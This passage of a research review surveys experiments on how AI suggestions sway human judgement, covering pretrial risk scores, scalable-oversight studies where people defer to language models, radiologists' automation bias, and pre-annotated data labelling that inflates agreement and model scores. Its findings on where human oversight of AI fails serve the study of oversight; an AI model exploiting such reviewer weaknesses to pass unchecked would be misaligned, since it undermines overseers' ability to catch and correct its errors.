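Green and Chen recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,156 estimated the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or miss a court date, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would fail to repay a loan. Each participant read 40 short profiles and chose a probability for each, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Participants earned $2 plus up to $2 more for accuracy. The profiles came from real records, so Green and Chen knew how each case had turned out.

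The score was mediocre. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, it rated the first as riskier about 66% of the time (71% for the equivalent loan comparison). Participants worked under one of six conditions:

- *Baseline*: the profile alone.
- *Plain display*: the profile and the score.
- *Default*: the same, with the score's value already selected on the form.
- *Update*: a first answer without the score, then a second answer with it.
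- *Explanation*: the score, with the features that raised or lowered it.
- *Feedback*: the score, and after each answer, what actually happened.

To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared each prediction *p* with the score *r* and with *b*, the average Baseline prediction for the same case:

influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

If Baseline participants put a defendant's risk at 30% and the score is 50%, someone who answers 40% has an influence of 0.5. In the Update condition, *b* is the person's own first answer. An average influence of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the score, or that half the participants copied it and half ignored it, so influence is only loosely comparable to a following rate.

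For accuracy, they used one minus the squared error of each prediction, so that 1 is a perfect score.

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Plain display | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Update, first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Update, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The Default condition did not differ significantly in accuracy from plain display. This is weak evidence about rubber-stamping because the score was more accurate than the participants. People were also more accurate in the conditions where they matched the score more often, so a default that made them follow it more would probably have improved their results. Green and Chen break down the score's influence by the defendant's race and give no average for each condition, so it is unclear whether pre-selecting the score influenced people more than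 displaying it beside the form. Changing the selection also took only one click.

Update was the most accurate condition in both settings, although its lead over plain display was small. About 70% of its gain over Baseline for pretrial cases, and about 75% for loans, was already present in participants' first answers, before they saw the score for the case at hand. They had apparently learned to estimate better from the scores on earlier cases. This learning is useful in forecasting, but in a consulted case it means that even an answer the reviewer gives before seeing the prediction can be partly influenced by the system, through previous cases.

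Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the score more when it was more accurate. They tested five conditions in two settings and found this in one of the ten combinations, the Explanation condition for loans. In three combinations, people relied on the score less when it was more accurate, and in the other six there was no relationship.

The task partly explains this seemingly damning result. If a defendant with a 30% risk misses a court date, the score looks wrong in hindsight, but nothing in the profile would have revealed the error. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Jessica Hullman and colleagues that many such experiments give even an ideally rational person no way to identify the correct response. A reviewer has a better chance of catching an error that can be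 checked, such as a clause missing from a contract.

How much people relied on the score also depended on the defendant's race. With plain display, when the score was higher than the Baseline estimate, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The Update condition reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. A review team's average following rate could hide a difference like this, and reviewers would then accept wrong predictions more often for some groups than for others.

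*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment with 2,140 laypeople that separated estimates of risk from decisions about what to do. Showing people a risk score made their estimates more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. Participants deciding on government home-improvement loans became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. A displayed prediction can therefore change the values a reviewer applies as well as their view of the facts.

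### Answer if I know, otherwise defer

Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a 2022 study, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suspect that much of the gain came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

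The evidence comes from the conversations about factual questions. People who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. If careful cross-examination had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to right answers more often. The pattern is only suggestive, because people also need fewer messages for easy questions.

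A made-up example shows how the rule can look like oversight. Suppose there are 100 two-choice questions. A person knows the answers to 40 and would guess the rest, and the model is right on 70% of each kind. Alone, the person gets 70 right (40 plus half of 60), and so does the model. Under the rule, they get 82 right together (40 plus 70% of 60). The gain comes entirely from correcting the model's 12 errors on questions the person could already answer, while its 18 errors on the other questions go uncorrected.

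The person's following rate in this example is 0.6. If the questions become so hard that the person knows only 5 of them, the rate rises to 0.95, and the rule catches about one model error in twenty. Better models also make this worse, because the first mistakes to disappear are likely to be those an ordinary person would spot. The joint score can keep rising as the model improves, even while the person contributes less to it.

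Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, hard enough that few could do much better than guessing without help. Everyone could chat with the language model GPT-3.5. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, at 75%. A second group also saw the model's arguments for both answers and was right 73% of the time, about as often as the model.

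If unaided people would have scored 50%, they could reach 69% by following the model in about three quarters of cases and guessing in the rest, and 73% by following it in about nine cases out of ten. The improvement from two-sided arguments may therefore reflect better judgment or simply more deference, and accuracy figures cannot show which.

### Twenty minutes of research

The main study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, stated their confidence again, researched online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions the model had written to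 help them check its answer.

That comes to about 16 hours of research per person. At the end, people with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. The model was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer without reading it would have done slightly better than either group.

Participants also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even on the 12 questions that the model got wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have become less confident in the wrong answers. Because there were only 12 wrong answers, a few misleading topics could explain part of the increase for them.

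Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. According to their notes, many participants looked for something that contradicted the model, did not find it, and took this as support. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer if the reader would not recognise one. The list of research questions may have made this worse. Where the model's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

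All participants saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the study cannot show what they would have concluded without it. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that time alone protects judgment. Christiano's scheme allows a person to spend hours on a case when consulted, but if the prediction is on the screen from the start, they may spend some of that time looking for reasons to support it. However, the participants were not experts in the subjects, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate.

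### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Experts are prone to a related problem, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Radiology is a good place to study it because the people reading the images are trained, the images have known diagnoses, and AI suggestions are already in clinical use.

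In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A simulated AI system, presented as real, suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

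In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examine 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the AI made the opposite mistake, marking aneurysms (bulges in an artery) where there were none. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI.

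These results give rough estimates of the following rate *f* for *wrong* suggestions. For Dratsch and colleagues, *f* is accuracy with right suggestions minus accuracy with wrong ones, just as it is the difference between the two conditions with a randomised default. The other two studies compared wrong suggestions with no suggestion, so accuracy fell from the readers' own level *a* to (1 − *f*)*a*, and *f* is the proportional drop.

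| Study | Readers' experience | Correct in comparison condition | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Low | 80% (right suggestion) | 20% | 0.60 |
| | Moderate | 81% (right suggestion) | 25% | 0.57 |
| | High | 82% (right suggestion) | 46% | 0.37 |
| Taib and colleagues | Median 14 years | 71% (no AI) | 39% | 0.45 |
| Aneurysm study | Low | 63% (no AI) | 23% | 0.63 |
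| | Moderate | 60% (no AI) | 47% | 0.22 |
| | High | 63% (no AI) | 63% | 0 |

The estimates assume that cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard, and they count readers who moved partway towards a wrong suggestion as having followed it. Even so, most are higher than the 0.32 for taxpayers who saw an inflated income. At the rates for inexperienced readers, a system that learned the most common label would never correct its mistake.

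Experience helps, but the size of the benefit varies between studies. The zero for experienced readers of brain scans comes from only 30 readings. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that wrong AI feedback had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, a trade newsletter.

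In the British study, the AI did much more harm by failing to mark a cancer than by marking healthy tissue. When it wrongly flagged a normal mammogram, readers cleared the mammogram more often than they had without AI (39% against 21%). This may be because readers can check a marked area and dismiss the mark, but have nothing to prompt them to look when a mark is missing. The Finnish taxpayers behaved in much the same way when they stopped claiming deductions that the form left out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

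The order of the rounds could explain part of this, because every reader did the unaided round first. If readers were generally less inclined to flag anything in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women regardless of the AI.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. This difference is too small for inattention to easily explain a drop from 71% to 39%. Many readers probably looked at the image and still reached the wrong answer, which is not rubber-stamping but produces the same training label.

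Radiologists do better when their task is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists proofread 200 reports containing deliberate mistakes, such as omissions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89% of the mistakes and less senior ones 80%. Such mistakes are easier to recognise than a misjudged shadow on an image, so these results are only loosely comparable with those from image reading.

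### Doctors and drafted text

Most of these suggestions appeared beside the case, and the reader still had to enter an answer. AI-written drafts are closer to a pre-filled field, because a doctor can send one unchanged. They are not strictly defaults, since a draft has no effect unless someone sends it.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system where generative AI drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and improving the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Staff did not simply send whatever the model drafted, but these figures don't show whether they noticed mistakes in the drafts they used.

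A 2026 trial, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, offers more direct evidence in favour of expert review. General cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of these, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any hallucinations they missed. They also described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex.

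### Ignoring good advice

People also reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment, a fault called *algorithm aversion*. Earlier experiments cited by Green and Chen found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, which may be part of the reason. In individual cases, accepting a wrong suggestion is called *undercorrection* and rejecting a right one is called *overcorrection*.

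The US states of Kentucky and Virginia introduced risk scores partly to reduce the number of defendants held before trial. Judges often overrode the score when it recommended release, and relied on it less over time, so neither state achieved a lasting increase in releases. Some of these overrides may have been justified, since a judge sees things that a score leaves out. Researchers who interviewed and observed judges also found that they disliked the idea of a tool that might monitor or replace them.

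Doctors sometimes gain little from a capable model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model performed well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

Both faults can occur in the same people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants answered a question, saw an AI suggestion and could then change their answer.

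| Participants | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With experience of AI | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Without experience of AI | 51.0% | 40.2% |

When people had a wrong answer and were shown the right one, they kept their own about half the time. They accepted wrong suggestions in a third or more of cases. People with experience of AI were more sceptical of right and wrong suggestions alike, and only slightly better at telling them apart (a gap of 15 points, against 11 for the others). Simply making reviewers more suspicious would therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones.

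Overcorrection and undercorrection may harm decisions equally, but as training data, only an overcorrection shows what a person thinks.

### When people and machines work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

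People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. That loss was 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, there was instead a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no detectable difference.

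The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

They illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

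| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The hotel result fits the simple model of the following rate, since 0.73*f* + 0.55(1 − *f*) equals 69% when *f* is about 0.78. The bird result cannot fit, because no fixed mixture of 73% and 81% can produce 90%, so people must have followed the AI mainly when it was right. The model is therefore too pessimistic when reviewers know the subject, and a suggestion can then improve the label. Reviewers who don't know the subject seem to follow the AI almost blindly, and Recchia and colleagues expect this situation to become more common as AI systems improve.

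Losing to the AI alone matters less, of course, when the purpose of asking is to learn what people think.

### Newer models and missing feedback

Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate modern chatbots. Chatbots give reasons in confident prose, and in several later experiments researchers tested whether people can still tell good advice from bad.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The questions were difficult: in a preliminary test, people choosing between two options were right 47% of the time on average.

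When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, those with the reliable model were persuaded 67% of the time, and those with the always-wrong model 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable model persuaded people 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People started out trusting the model and lost that trust only when they saw evidence against it. In an experiment with feedback, they also trusted it more than a human adviser (83% against 65%).

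Like the group without feedback, a reviewer in counterfactual oversight usually doesn't learn the right answer afterwards, because the reviewer's own answer is supposed to serve as the right answer. If the system makes mistakes in some area, the reviewer may have no way to find out, and so no reason to become more careful.

Feedback doesn't always help, though. In Green and Chen's experiment, the Feedback condition was less accurate than plain display in both settings. After the first case, many participants seem to have moved towards predictions of 0% and 100%, since every outcome they saw was a yes or no. For pretrial cases, the share of predictions that matched the score fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% afterwards. One low-risk defendant missing a court date is weak evidence that the score was wrong. Jones and colleagues told people which answer was correct, which is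 far more informative.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the studies behind the meta-analysis and found the same dependence on feedback. When participants got both AI explanations and feedback on outcomes, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. This compares different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

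Other experiments suggest that people with a stake in the subject also follow wrong labels. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors agreed with wrong AI labels 66% of the time, and online workers 76%. A control group without AI labels made those mistakes significantly less often. Some people would have made the same mistakes without the labels, so neither percentage measures how often people followed them.

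In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer any of six questions. Those who could consult an AI declined less often than those who couldn't, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. "I don't know" answers are valuable to a system that predicts human judgment because they mark cases in which the system should be cautious too. A pre-filled field has the same drawback as AI advice, since it offers reviewers a definite answer before they have decided whether they have one.

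### Short sessions and long days

Berger and colleagues found that studies in this field typically consist of a single session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice or feedback. Only three of the ten studies that gave feedback examined how people's use of AI changed from one case to the next. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, over three times the median number of cases in these studies, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

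The suggestions in these experiments are also wrong much more often than those of most systems that companies use. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI was wrong on 47%. Researchers need many errors to measure anything in a short session. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a reader has to see 600 cases, or 20 sessions of typical length, to meet 12 wrong suggestions.

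A high error rate probably makes participants more suspicious than they would be at work, so the laboratory figures would understate how often people follow the machine's suggestions. De Haan and Linde's experiment points in this direction, since people kept choosing the default after 25 good defaults in a row. But the figures could also be too high, because a radiologist who misses a cancer in an experiment harms nobody and may take more care with a real patient. People also behave differently when they know they are being watched, especially when their eyes are being tracked.

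A reviewer who has to close 40 files in an afternoon gets tired and bored, and learns from experience that accepting the suggested answer is nearly always right. An experimental session of 30 cases ends before most of that can happen. The study by Recchia and colleagues came closer to real work, with 16 hours of research, but participants spread those hours over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes on each question.

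## Experiments on labelling data with suggested labels

The radiologists and online workers in these experiments were deciding individual cases, whereas the purpose of data labelling is to collect the answers. Companies that build AI systems pay people to sort images, tag text and copy figures out of documents, and often have a machine propose each label first, so that the person only has to confirm or correct it. This practice, called pre-annotation, is the closest everyday equivalent of a consulted case with the answer already filled in, because the reply goes into a training set.

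Pre-annotation can save a lot of time and improve the labels. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, describe a comparison from the early 1990s by the builders of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has a grammatical label. Labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a machine's labels, and led to twice as much disagreement between labellers and about 50% more errors.

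### Checking another person's codes

Survey organisations had a version of this problem before machines proposed labels. A coder turns an open-ended answer, such as a description of someone's job, into a category number, and a second person checks it. In *dependent verification*, the checker sees the first coder's code and looks for mistakes. In *independent verification*, the checker codes the case without seeing the first code, and someone compares the two. A consulted case gets dependent verification if its field is pre-filled and independent verification if the field is blank.

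Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that people checking codes missed at least half of the errors. People checking lists of homes did better, adding 81% of the homes that the first list had left out, perhaps because a missing house is easier to notice than a doubtful category. Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more, and the second coder also makes mistakes.

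A checker who misses half of the first coder's errors has a following rate of close to 0.5 or more for wrong codes, if the checker would rarely make the same mistakes working alone. The first coder in dependent verification is often a person, so trust in machines is not needed to explain such a rate.

According to the theory behind dependent verification, checkers have four tendencies. They try to save mental effort. They use shortcuts, such as a first impression of how good the earlier work is. Their liking for or trust in the source can outweigh their reasoning about the case. They also expect the earlier answers to follow some logic, so they give a random mistake more credit than it deserves. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to machine suggestions and tested the first three tendencies in a large experiment.

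### Ten emissions tables

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, attributed to an AI, for one year and one category of emissions, and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables, and experts had established the right answers. Neither "correct" nor "incorrect" was preselected, so the figure was a suggestion and not a default.

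The experiment varied three things at random, which made eight groups:

- *Correction*: half the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. The others only had to click.
- *First impression*: the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- *Bonus*: half could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Participants caught some kinds of mistakes in the suggestions much more often than others.

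| Mistake in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the definitions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them to see the problem. On another table the suggestion was right, but participants had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% of them judged it correctly.

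A model that learned the most common label from these answers would stop getting digits wrong but would still violate the definitions, because 69% of the labels would contain that mistake. Human review would remove the errors that a simple program could have found by comparing numbers, but leave those that require judgment. No group worked without suggestions, so it is unknown how much of the 69% is due to them. Some participants would presumably have misread the definitions anyway, so 69% is an upper bound on how often participants made these errors because they followed the suggestion.

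Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no measurable difference to how people treated the next seven. Three tables is a short history compared with the 25 good defaults in de Haan and Linde's experiment, so the two results need not conflict.

The bonus didn't help either, though it was small and most participants had little chance of winning it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that bonuses for correct ratings neither raised the accuracy of raters with AI assistance nor reduced their over-reliance on it, although earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher pay did reduce over-reliance.

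Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered an apparently unrelated survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half rejected more correct suggestions, but they also caught more incorrect ones and were more accurate overall. The link held after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like the half that favoured AI, so ordinary recruitment may bring in mostly people who favour AI. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people, may miss errors when they check their own systems.

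The time participants spent on each table did not indicate the quality of their answers, just as completion times had not identified the taxpayers who accepted an inflated income. Participants spent 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 on tables with right ones, and they spent equally long on their correct and incorrect answers. In the regression, participants who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better, but the simple correlation between total time and performance was close to zero.

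### The required correction

Participants who had to type the right value as a correction marked fewer suggestions incorrect. They undercorrected more, which supports the idea that people accept suggestions to save effort. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they overcorrected less, but the regression showed no significant difference in accuracy.

With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy can rise by 2 points in several ways. For example, undercorrection could rise by 1 percentage point while overcorrection falls by 6 ((3 × 6 − 4 × 1) ÷ 7 = 2). Where 95% of suggestions are right, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy by almost 6 points, even though more of the wrong suggestions get through. Accepting every suggestion therefore gives a higher accuracy score when the system is better.

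So the higher score does not show that typing made people more careful. A participant who suspects a figure but can't work out the right one may click "correct" to move on. That label is accurate only if the suspicion was mistaken, and either way it doesn't record the participant's doubt. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

### Labels with no single right answer

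Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied labels on which reasonable people differ. Asking for such labels is closer to asking overseers for their opinion than asking for an emissions figure, which is right or wrong. Annotators decided which of 20 labels, such as the influence of family and friends or mistrust of vaccines, applied to each of 200 quotes from group conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

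One group worked without help. Three others saw labels proposed by the language model GPT-4. The first saw them as a line of text, the second as a line of text that named AI as the source, and the third as highlighted answers on the form, which comes close to a default. In total, 410 people took part, including those in partial repeats with the model Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

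| Annotators who chose a label that GPT-4 proposed | Without seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted labels.

The jump from 40% to about 84% exaggerates how often individual annotators deferred to the suggestions, because the labels were decided by majority vote. If each annotator has a 45% chance of choosing a proposed label, at least three out of five choose it 41% of the time. If the chance rises to 70%, the majority chooses it 84% of the time. Annotators would produce that rise by following the suggestion about 45% of the time and otherwise choosing as they would unaided (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.70). This estimate is rough because it treats every proposed label as equally plausible. On that assumption, all five unaided annotators would have agreed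 on only 2% of the labels, but they agreed on 8%. Still, the estimate suggests that suggestions can lead the majority to choose most of the proposed labels even if annotators decide more than half of their answers independently.

Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to simple comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. People were evidently still reading, so rubber-stamping can't be the whole explanation. Many annotators may have found the model's interpretation plausible once they had seen it. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people labelling political bias in news, also found that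 AI help raised confidence, whether or not the AI's answer matched the reference label. A developer who gave more weight to confident labels would therefore also give more weight to some of the AI's mistakes.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as an answer key to score the models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. A perfect match scores 1. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. For one label, about trust and rapport with community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

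The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department planning a campaign could have drawn the wrong conclusion from that.

GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided annotators' labels. Using one model to check the other would therefore have made both look better than a human check did. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may label inconsistently or be unusually open to suggestion, and that experts might keep to their own readings. They also suspect that the models sometimes used a label in a different sense than people did, in which case the suggestions changed what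 the label meant.

### Why agreement misleads

Buyers of labelled data often judge its quality by how often labellers agree. This is sound if the labellers work independently, since two people seldom make the same mistake by chance, but not if both have seen the same suggested label.

Suppose two people answer yes/no questions. Each is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. A machine that is also wrong in 10% of cases then shows both of them its answer. Each person follows it in 60% of cases and answers the rest as before.

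| Per 1,000 cases | Working alone | Seeing the same suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by each labeller | 100 | 100 |
| Cases in which two labellers agree | 820 | 885 |
| Cases in which both are wrong | 10 | 42 |
| Wrong majority among three labellers | 28 | 75 |
| Wrong majority among a very large number | 0 | 100 |

With suggested labels, each labeller is exactly as accurate as before, but labellers agree more often and share four times as many errors. Hiring more labellers cancels out individual mistakes when they work without suggestions. But when they see suggestions, 64% of them give the wrong answer whenever the machine does, so the majority repeats each of the machine's mistakes.

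Fort and Sagot saw signs of this with two annotators who labelled the parts of speech in English sentences. The annotators first labelled 50 sentences by hand. Later they labelled half of them again with suggestions from a good program (96.4% accurate) and the other half with suggestions from a weak one (81.6%). On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.947 by hand, 0.983 with the good program and 0.944 with the weak one.

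Some of the extra agreement came from improved accuracy. The less accurate annotator improved with both programs, from 94.1% to 97.1% with the good one. But the more accurate annotator fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the weak one, making about 22 errors in 523 words instead of 10. The new errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated better without suggestions.

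With the good program, the better annotator's accuracy hardly changed, but scattered errors gave way to repeated ones, typically labelling a past participle as an adjective, as the program often did. Scattered errors give a model no pattern to learn and are outweighed by enough correct examples, but a model can learn an error that recurs on the same kind of word. The experiment had only two annotators and 25 sentences per program, so it illustrates this effect better than it measures it.

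Other studies of pre-annotation are more favourable. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that suggestions from an accurate program made labelling sentence structure faster and more consistent without lowering quality. *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2012) reported time savings of 3% to 29% with no loss of agreement or performance. Beck and colleagues object that studies like Lingren's often measure quality by agreement, which shared suggestions can inflate. This objection is weaker where researchers compare labels with a separate reference, as the Penn Treebank's builders did.

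In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), people who saw suggested labels were 6% more accurate than people who didn't, and suggestions from a weak model helped about as much as those from a strong one. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted about 70% of suggestions throughout the task and corrected many of the wrong ones, with no sign that their trust grew over time.

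Suggestions can also influence the labels people give later without them, as the risk scores did in Green and Chen's experiment. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts who saw suggestions agreed with the model more than colleagues who saw none. After the suggestions stopped, this tendency faded in one of the two subject areas but persisted in the other.

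The labels used to score accuracy also have to be independent of the AI, because if they share a mistake with it, a person who accepts that mistake counts as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, with and without help from an AI trained on that collection's labels. Judged by those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers, and found 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy by the panel's labels rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The panel's labels were also an uncertain standard, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and having only 27 images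 makes a real benefit harder to detect.

### From people to a model and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from one group of people to a model, then to a second group of people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labelled 65% of new sets "sad".

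New participants then worked through 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own. The share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 50% at the start to 61% in the last block. Participants gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they had picked up a habit and were not copying.

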